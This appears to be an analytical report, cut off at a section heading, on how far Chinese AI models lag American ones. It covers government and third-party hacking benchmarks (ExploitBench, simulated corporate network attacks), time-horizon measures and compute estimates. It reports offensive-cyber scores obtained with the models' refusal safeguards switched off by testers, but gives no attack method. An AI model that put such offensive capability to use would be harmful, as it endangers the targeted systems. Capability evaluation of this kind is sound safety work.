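A question set counts single answers, so a model that gets 93% of them right looks almost as good as one that gets 98.7%. In a long task, errors compound. Suppose a task has n steps, a model completes each step with probability r, and any failure ends the attempt. The model's chance of finishing is then:

P = rⁿ

A model that is 98.7% reliable at each step finishes a 32-step task about 65% of the time, while a model that is 93% reliable finishes about 10% of the time. In real tasks, a mistake doesn't always lead to failure, because a model can notice it and try something else. Recovering from mistakes is a separate skill that question sets rarely test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* finds that models can finish longer tasks mainly because they are more reliable and adapt better to mistakes, along with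 being better at reasoning and using tools.

Long tasks are also less open to contamination, because a model in a simulated network has to react to whatever it finds there. If the task has a checkable end, graders can score it by whether the model reached the goal, without judging how good the attempt was.

However, programs can check only some kinds of work, chiefly coding, mathematics and hacking, and a developer can use reinforcement learning to improve its models at these without improving them much at other work. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, added more open-ended tasks to its suite (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI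 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A Chinese model could therefore match an American one at hacking and still be worse, or better, at choosing what to research next.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly ran two tests on Kimi K3 in July 2026, in the week after its release. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model is told about each flaw and scored on how far it gets towards a working attack. The most serious outcome is full code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the testers estimate would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

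| Result | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Full code execution on ExploitBench | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed on The Last Ones | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete runs of The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The ExploitBench figure for the American models is an average from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The other figures come from UK AISI and CAISI. K3 was clearly better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking, which scored 24% on ExploitBench and averaged 11 steps on the network.

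Ten runs is a small sample, but the difference in complete runs is too large to attribute to luck. If K3 were as good as the two best American models, a gap as large as one success in 10 runs against 13 in 20 would occur less than 1% of the time. The models' underlying skill may differ less than these totals suggest. By the formula above, models that complete 93% and 98.7% of single steps would complete 10% and 65% of full runs.

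K3 was much closer to the American models of a few months earlier. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs in the spring of 2026, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in two, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that succeeded in six of ten, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Moonshot thus released a model that could finish the attack at least occasionally about three months after Anthropic had, but by then American models could finish it more often than not.

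The two agencies called their assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published K3's weights, and because of how it hosted the model, the testers ran only some of their usual tests. They also used a method based on item response theory to give K3 an overall hacking score. That score uses only the ExploitBench results and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores, so it is less certain than the results on the two individual tests.

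The testers switched off the safeguards that normally make the American models refuse such work, so the comparison measures what the models can do. The gap would look different to an ordinary customer, who would use the American models with those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the tasks.

### What holds Kimi K3 back

The number of steps a model completes in a simulated network doesn't show whether it got stuck because it doesn't know enough about hacking or because it lost track of a long task. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran its own copy of K3 on three sets of tasks of increasing length and difficulty and described the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

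K3 did well on short, self-contained problems and solved several difficult ones. It was also the first open-weight model in Irregular's tests to complete a task on CyScenarioBench, which consists of attacks with many stages. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but had never finished a task. K3 made progress on FrontierCyber, which requires a model to find new weaknesses in real software, but did not complete any tasks.

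Irregular concluded that K3 trails the best closed models more in reliability and efficiency over long periods than in security knowledge. This fits the contrast between question sets and long tasks, but is less consistent with ExploitBench, where K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of 41 separate flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests another cause, that Anthropic's filters kept advanced hacking out of any Claude answers Moonshot might have used to train K3.

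Irregular's tests also give a rough measure of K3's lag behind closed models. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models first completed tasks in early 2026, and K3 did so within several months. But a first success is a low bar, and Irregular doesn't state how many tasks the best closed models complete.

### AISI's estimate of the lag

UK AISI published a more systematic estimate shortly before the weights of K3 came out. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. The estimate is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are both Chinese.

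AISI gives an open-weight model a set of hacking tasks, looks for the closed model that performs about as well, and counts the months between their release dates. It does this separately for short tasks and for simulated networks. The 70 short tasks range from problems for a technically trained novice to eight that require more than ten years of experience. Each model gets five attempts at each short task and ten runs on the networks.

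| Chinese model | Short tasks: similar to | Lag | The Last Ones: similar to | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | weaker than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 7 months |

The range of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two. V4-Pro did worse on the network than Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro must therefore have lagged by more than seven months on long attacks, consistent with the eight months CAISI estimated for its general ability. UK AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

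In internal tests, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The gap had apparently narrowed since then, but mostly in comparison with American models from before April 2026. That month, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

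### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5

Moonshot's next model did repeat them. On 8 December 2026, UK AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that K3.1 Pro, released in October, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Both models attacked three new simulated networks with better defences than The Last Ones. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with antivirus software and other basic protections. Doing Life Advanced is a harder version in which the model starts outside the network. The hardest, Zero Energy, has no deliberately planted weaknesses. Faisal (2026), *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the detailed results.

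| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life, complete runs | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life, average steps | 20 of 23 | 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced, complete runs | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, complete runs | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro completed three of ten runs on Doing Life and Mythos 5 completed two of ten, which is too small a difference to show that K3.1 Pro is better. Two identical models that each succeed a quarter of the time would get different totals in about four out of five such comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5.

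AISI would need about 290 runs of each model to distinguish a 30% success rate from a 20% one by the usual statistical standards. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful run of K3.1 Pro cost about 42 dollars. If failed runs cost the same, 290 runs of this model on this one network would cost roughly 12,000 dollars. The existing data are consistent with K3.1 Pro being somewhat better than Mythos 5, somewhat worse or equal, so they support no stronger claim than AISI's word "comparably".

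K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same. The true lag could be longer, because an earlier American model, such as the May version of Mythos Preview, may also be able to complete Doing Life two or three times in ten. If so, K3.1 Pro has matched a level that American models reached before June. Mythos 5 was also no longer Anthropic's most capable model by December.

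Two of the best American models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, beat Zero Energy in every run they completed, although AISI noted that a set-up error had given them extra access at the start. GPT-6 Astra was already available when Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, so on this test the Chinese model trailed an older American one. Martin writes that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the abilities of today's best closed models in 2027.

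None of these networks had people or software actively defending them, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. This limits what the tests show about attacks on real companies, but it matters less for comparing the models, since all of them faced the same conditions. AISI did not test K3.1 Pro at developing exploits, the skill in which K3 had trailed most clearly in July.

### Do the tests underrate Chinese models?

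A test can understate what a model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation. The agent software that runs the commands, the wording of the instructions and the settings may all work best with the models the testers first built them for. AISI says its July set-up "likely slightly underestimates" open-weight models, because AISI made no special effort to tune it for them.

A more specific form of the objection concerns token limits. On The Last Ones, every model could use at most 100 million tokens per run, so a model that needs more tokens to reach the same result will run out sooner. Moonshot's models use a lot of tokens. Artificial Analysis counted 150 million output tokens when it ran K3.1 Pro through its index in October, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot's published scores for K3 also come from its maximum-effort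 setting, typically with many more tokens than Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's Sol use in similar tests.

The same number of tokens also costs very different amounts depending on the model. At the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of the Opus run, V4-Pro could use about seven billion tokens.

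However, more tokens would probably not have changed AISI's July estimate much. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, whereas a model limited only by its token budget would still have been making progress when it ran out. On the short tasks, UK AISI repeated the comparison with a full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens for each, instead of 2.5 million per attempt, and the Chinese models still matched the same American ones.

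The objection is harder to dismiss for K3, which may well have got further than step 17 with a higher token limit. The joint assessment doesn't show whether it was still advancing when its tokens ran out. In the December test, AISI gave K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 the same agent software and 200 million tokens per run, and K3.1 Pro did as well as Mythos 5. So the institute's methods don't prevent a Chinese model from catching up. But K3.1 Pro's improvement over K3 can't be credited to Moonshot's training alone, because the test networks and the token limit had both changed.

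### Time horizons and other long tasks

Hacking is only one kind of long task. For software work more generally, the best-known measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can finish. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve of this form to each model's results:

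p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the model's time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

If horizons grow at a steady rate, the gap between two models can be converted into months. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for the best models, so a model with a quarter of the leader's horizon would be eight months behind. But how hard it is to double a horizon depends on its starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

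For Chinese models, METR's early results agree with the hacking tests. METR found that DeepSeek's models of mid-2025 were about as capable of autonomous work as the best models of late 2024, a lag of more than half a year. When METR introduced a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it retested only 14 of its 33 earlier models. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), one reason for leaving a model out was that it had been far from the frontier at release. A forum user, louismegatron, noted in *louismegatron's shortform* that the new series still had no Chinese model in the spring. METR's 2025 measurements can't show where K3 or K3.1 Pro stands.

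louismegatron used METR's older data to argue that a Chinese model can often match a leading American one if it simply tries twice, and still cost less. A model that succeeds with probability p will succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so two attempts raise a 40% chance to 64%. This works only if the attempts are independent and the user can recognise a success. A model that fails for lack of some particular skill will usually fail again. For routine programming with good automatic checks, the argument has force. It does little for tasks such as those in ExploitBench that K3 didn't finish once.

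Moonshot's own results on long coding tasks are much more favourable than AISI's results on hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which an agent works at a computer's command line and must pass strict checks, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On Moonshot's internal benchmark of long coding projects, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% and K3 just under 56%. As an example of sustained work, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro built a simulation of a walking human and refined it over 167 assignments. The figure initially collapsed almost at once, but by the end it could walk for 11.2 seconds.

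Moonshot chose these results itself, and K3.1 Pro scored about half as much as GPT-6 Astra on Surge AI's engineering tasks. But the Terminal-Bench result is at least plausible, because Moonshot put much of K3.1 Pro's extra training into reinforcement learning on similar tasks. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro beats GPT-6 Astra at command-line work, but only GPT-6 Astra can break into Zero Energy.

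## How much computing power each side has

OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. China's companies and public bodies together had access to perhaps 2.8 million, including chips they rented abroad. Compute limits how many ideas a developer can try, how much it can train and how many customers it can serve, though it doesn't determine how good a single model will be. Few companies disclose how much they have, so nearly every figure is an estimate.

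### How outsiders estimate compute

Electricity is the most direct evidence of a lab's computing power. OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres over several years: about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into computing speed, using assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI had. That works out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent in 2025, down from 1.9 in 2023, because newer chips calculate more per watt. Applying the 2023 rate to 2025 would understate OpenAI's compute by more than 40%.

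OpenAI's spending can be used to check the estimates of its computing capacity. The company reportedly paid 16 billion dollars for cloud compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If its capacity grew at a steady percentage rate from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents that year, it averaged about 900,000. That works out to roughly 2 dollars per H100-equivalent per hour, a believable rental price.

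Capital spending is a less precise guide, because it covers buildings and power equipment as well as chips, and the chips may be used for other work. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Outside analysts think Meta used about half of its machine-learning compute in mid-2025 to choose which posts and ads to show users.

Researchers usually start with chip sales when they estimate a whole country's computing power. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million were running at that point if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

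All these methods end in the same unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, as Epoch AI does. By this measure, Nvidia's older A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, Huawei's Ascend 910C as 0.77, and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5.

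Peak speed doesn't account for memory, the connections between chips or software quality. By that measure, the H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100, yet its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at serving models to users. Peak speed may also overstate the performance of Huawei's chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites tests by DeepSeek in which the 910C reached about 60% of an H100's performance. At that rate, the 650,000 910Cs in ChinaTalk's count would be equivalent to 390,000 H100s instead of 499,000.

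### National totals

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese users had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The total consists of legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips rented abroad. It is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks, or about 14 million H100-equivalents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) uses a figure of 16 million for the main American cloud providers. The American companies therefore have five to six times as much compute as China. This comparison counts the chips that Chinese companies rent from American clouds twice, once for each side. If China's total includes only the chips in China, about 1.8 million, the ratio is closer to nine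 to one.

The newest comparison is in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy. It estimates that the compute installed in the United States is about six times the total available to Chinese firms, before any tightening of controls. This ratio is probably a better guide to late 2026 than the earlier chip counts, because the world's stock of compute roughly tripled in 2025 and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026.

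Official Chinese figures are broadly compatible with ChinaTalk's. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an official total of 788 exaflops for June 2025, or 788 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 16-bit precision. An H100 performs 989 × 10¹² such operations per second, so the total equals about 800,000 H100s. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gives 1,590 exaflops for the end of the year. If that figure also assumes 16-bit precision, it equals 1.6 million H100s, slightly fewer than the 1.8 million ChinaTalk counts inside China.

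A second article, ChinaTalk's *A Demand-Side Analysis*, also arrives at 2.8 million, by estimating how much compute China needs. It estimates that serving users takes 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. It raises this to 431,000 by assuming that chips in service are busy 55% of the time, then adds 128,000 for training. Finally, it divides the total by 20%, the share of all the chips China has bought that it assumes are working at any moment.

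The match between the two articles is weaker support than it looks, because the author considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible for the last step. The total is 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%. His central figure also implies that over two million H100-equivalents are in reserve, in transit or idle. That is hard to reconcile with Moonshot turning away subscribers, unless the idle chips belong to other owners or are poorly suited to the work.

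### Where China's compute comes from

ChinaTalk's count divides as follows:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

**Legal purchases.** This estimate is the most reliable because Nvidia publishes its accounts. About 217,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than half of the total, are A100s, A800s and H800s that Chinese companies bought before the October 2023 rules. These are good training chips, but they are now at least three years old. Most of the rest comes from 1.5 million H20s. ChinaTalk counts no H20 deliveries after April 2025, although Washington allowed sales again that summer.

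The much faster H200 had added very little to China's computing power by July 2026. In January the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began deciding licence applications for such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and proof that American buyers have enough supply, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The licences still existed in December, when Rhodium Group treated withdrawing them as a step a stricter government might take.

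**Smuggled chips.** ChinaTalk starts from an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and adds 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 from its own simulation. The simulation draws each unknown quantity at random from a plausible range, 200,000 times, to get a spread of results. ChinaTalk raised the 2025 figure from 240,000 to 312,000 in response to news of a single plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

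Later estimates are higher still. In November 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the models Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gets its figure by assuming that each chip uses one kilowatt. At OpenAI's 2025 average of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, 1.5 gigawatts would be nearly 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is close to the top of Epoch AI's range, but SemiAnalysis's estimate covers almost another year of shipments.

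Trade statistics support the view that AI servers are smuggled into China on a large scale. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where they are sent, so a server that reaches China from Taiwan through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) finds that China reports 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan reports exports to China. Ordinary servers account for some of this gap, but those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost 350,000 to 450,000 dollars each on average, a price that fits AI servers. *No Red Flags* puts the value of this trade at 11 billion dollars or more in 2026. At 400,000 dollars each, that is 27,500 servers. If each held eight B200s, they would add about 550,000 H100-equivalents in one year.

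**Chinese-made chips.** Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100-equivalents, and nine smaller companies account for the rest. The chips' usefulness is less certain than their number. By July 2026, domestic chips made up more than half of the Chinese market, but Nvidia still dominated the training of leading models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

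**Chips rented abroad.** This is the largest and least certain item. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned companies need a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere outside the United States (Quartz, 2026). But they could legally rent the same chips from a foreign owner. They can also legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least 4.6 billion dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and others, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). ChinaTalk's estimate adds up known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and multiplies the total by a factor to account for undiscovered ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets much wider bounds, from 670,000 to 9 million. The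 upper bound is what would be left for Chinese customers after American labs had rented their share, so it is a poor guide to actual use.

The delay in sending data over long distances probably doesn't prevent Chinese labs from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk suspects it does. The chips in a training run exchange data mostly with one another inside the data centre, and the researchers in Beijing only need to send instructions and receive results. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained K3 in Thailand, at least one Chinese lab has already done this. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a more serious obstacle.

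A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires data centres to have a licence to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, even if the data centre is in a third country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except shipments to American companies. Data centre operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). By early December, SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion in delayed or cancelled cloud business.

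Smuggled and rented chips together make up about half of ChinaTalk's total, and Grunewald estimates a similar share. Chinese companies could therefore lose access to up to about 36% of their compute under the November rule, including many of their fastest chips.

### What individual labs have

The sixfold gap in national computing power understates the gap between labs, because China's compute is spread across dozens of developers, cloud companies and public bodies. A training run can use only the chips that one developer controls. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the national total would have 280,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what xAI used at the end of 2025.

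MiniMax and Z.ai are the best-documented Chinese labs because they disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. Anthropic spent about 6.5 billion dollars, just over 40% of what OpenAI spent, so MiniMax and Z.ai together spent less than 650 million dollars. At 2 dollars an hour each, that would rent fewer than 40,000 H100-equivalents for the year.

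*Why America Wins*, a 2025 essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced compute at barely 1%. The world's stock grew that year from the equivalent of about 7 million Nvidia H100 chips to 20 million, so 1% could be anywhere from 70,000 to 200,000.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Date | Source and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | December 2025 | Epoch AI, disclosed power capacity |
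| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | December 2025 | Epoch AI, estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | December 2025 | Epoch AI, known data centres, spending and a rival's memo |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | December 2025 | Epoch AI, known data centres |
| DeepSeek | 70,000 to 200,000 | none | 2025 | calculated from AI Futures Project |
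| MiniMax and Z.ai together | under 40,000 | none | average for 2025 | calculated from Epoch AI, spending |

The American figures are for the end of the year, while the figure for MiniMax and Z.ai is a yearly average, which makes the gap look larger than it is. Anthropic's yearly average was about 370,000. The American figures have also changed since then. In 2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI planned to spend 50 billion dollars on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025.

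Moonshot, which has come closest to the American labs on tests, is much less well documented than MiniMax or Z.ai. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The figures for MiniMax, Z.ai and DeepSeek fall mostly within that range.

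ByteDance may be an exception. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that it was considering capital spending of up to $70 billion that year, up from about $25 billion in 2025 (cited in Aesop Academy, 2026). Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years and that Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. He put the combined 2026 plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion. ByteDance's budget would be in the same class as those of large American technology companies, but the company can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips for use in China, and it also has to run Douyin, TikTok's sister app, and other services.

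Beijing could in principle make one lab much stronger by pooling the country's chips. Half of the compute on Chinese territory would give that lab about 900,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI had at the end of 2025 and less than Anthropic had. But the stock includes several generations of Nvidia chips and chips from ten Chinese designers, which run different software, and much of it already serves customers.

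### What labs spend compute on

Besides pre-training and post-training, a developer needs compute for experiments, usually on small models, to find out which designs and data work. It also needs compute for inference, which means running the finished model for customers.

The final training run uses a small part of an AI company's compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final runs. Epoch AI found that final runs also accounted for a minority of research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments and could put a larger share into its final runs. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's was not.

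A cluster of 10,000 H100s, less than half a percent of China's estimated total, is enough to pre-train a large model. The example model in the first section needs 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the cluster uses 40% of its peak speed for the model's own calculations, a share known as model FLOPs utilization, it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finishes pre-training in less than 18 days. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, which would take about 12 days on a cluster of that size.

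A lab that is short of chips can therefore reserve enough for its final training run by testing fewer ideas, making customers wait, or refusing new subscribers, as Moonshot did. This is why RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls hurt a country's whole AI industry before they affect any single training run. One excellent Chinese model is poor evidence that the controls have failed, since a lab can train it in a few weeks on a small fraction of the country's chips. If the controls were working, Chinese labs would run fewer experiments and serve fewer customers, and their later models would eventually suffer.

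Reinforcement learning makes limited computing power more of a problem for Chinese labs, because it requires many attempts at each task, and each attempt at a long agent task takes a lot of computing power. But generating attempts is the same kind of work as serving users, so chips such as the H20 should be more useful for reinforcement learning than their H100-equivalent figures suggest.

Chinese labs can also get around the shortage of compute for serving, because most of their models are open-weight and data centres full of American chips already serve them (Bresnick 2026, *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*). The November rule covers compute for Chinese companies, so it doesn't appear to stop an American cloud provider from running Kimi or DeepSeek for its own customers. This spreads the models but gives their developers no more chips for research.

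### Does less compute mean a growing lag?

Blablová and Rahman, writing for Epoch AI in July 2025, expected China to be at a substantial disadvantage in scaling up AI for at least the rest of the decade. Chinese factories could not make enough advanced chips, and developers found Huawei's software unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman concluded that training frontier models would cost China much more, not that China would be unable to do it.

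Some people go further and argue that a country with less compute must fall steadily further behind. That doesn't follow. If the leader's compute multiplies by g each year and the leader has R times as much as the follower, then the follower has what the leader had this long ago:

lag in compute (years) = ln R ÷ ln g

OpenAI's compute has grown about fourfold a year, so a lab with a tenth as much is about 20 months behind in compute. That lag stays the same if both labs' compute grows at the same rate, and lengthens only if the follower's grows more slowly. In 2025, OpenAI's compute grew fourfold while the world's total stock of compute grew threefold. A Chinese lab whose compute grew only as fast as the world's would fall about two and a half months further behind OpenAI each year.

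Chinese labs also lag much less in model quality than in compute. K3 was about five months behind the American trend on Epoch AI's capability index, but Chinese labs are well over a year behind in compute by almost any estimate. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who credits the smaller lag in quality to more efficient model designs, which Chinese labs developed because they had fewer chips. Chan adds smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation.

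The best Chinese models went from nine months behind in the spring of 2026 to about five in July, while the leading American labs were adding compute faster than the world as a whole. This is evidence against a steadily growing lag. In August, *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies (BOFIT), described China as catching up despite scarce compute.

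But Chinese labs built these models while they could still rent chips in Southeast Asia, so the models' results can't show how well the labs would do without rented chips. Rhodium Group calculates that strictly enforcing limits on renting and smuggling, and ending H200 licences, would double the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from six to 12. With compute growing fourfold a year, each doubling of this ratio adds six months to China's lag in compute. By 2030, the ratio in this scenario would be between five and 17, depending on how many chips China can make itself. If Washington instead let Chinese companies rent chips through American clouds, the ratio would peak at seven in 2027 and fall to between three and five by 2030.

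Some observers already expect Chinese models to fall further behind as well. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) forecasts that the American lead will grow from between three and six months to nine months, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) also gives nine months as the upper limit. Even if these forecasts are right, a nine-month gap would only return China to where it was in the spring of 2026.

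Money can't easily close the gap in computing power. DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than available compute to spend it on, according to *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026). DeepSeek had raised roughly 15 billion dollars by November. At the 2 dollars an hour that OpenAI paid per H100-equivalent in 2025, that would rent about 850,000 of them for a year, more than xAI had. From February, however, a data centre in a third country will need an American licence to rent that compute to DeepSeek.

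## Chinese AI chips: what has shipped and how good it is

If Chinese labs lose access to the Nvidia chips they rent abroad, they will depend more on accelerators made in China, most of which come from Huawei. Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950DT, went into service in September 2026. Huawei designed it partly for training, but DeepSeek, its largest known customer, plans to use it only for serving models to users.

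China has domestic chips that can train large models, but none that rivals Nvidia's current products. Meituan reports training LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Huawei launched its older Ascend 910 series as a training chip in 2019 and now makes it by the hundred thousand, though its newer 950DT may not have shipped in volume yet. Nvidia's GB300 has about five times the raw speed of a 950DT and probably does eight to ten times as much training work.

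### What training requires beyond serving

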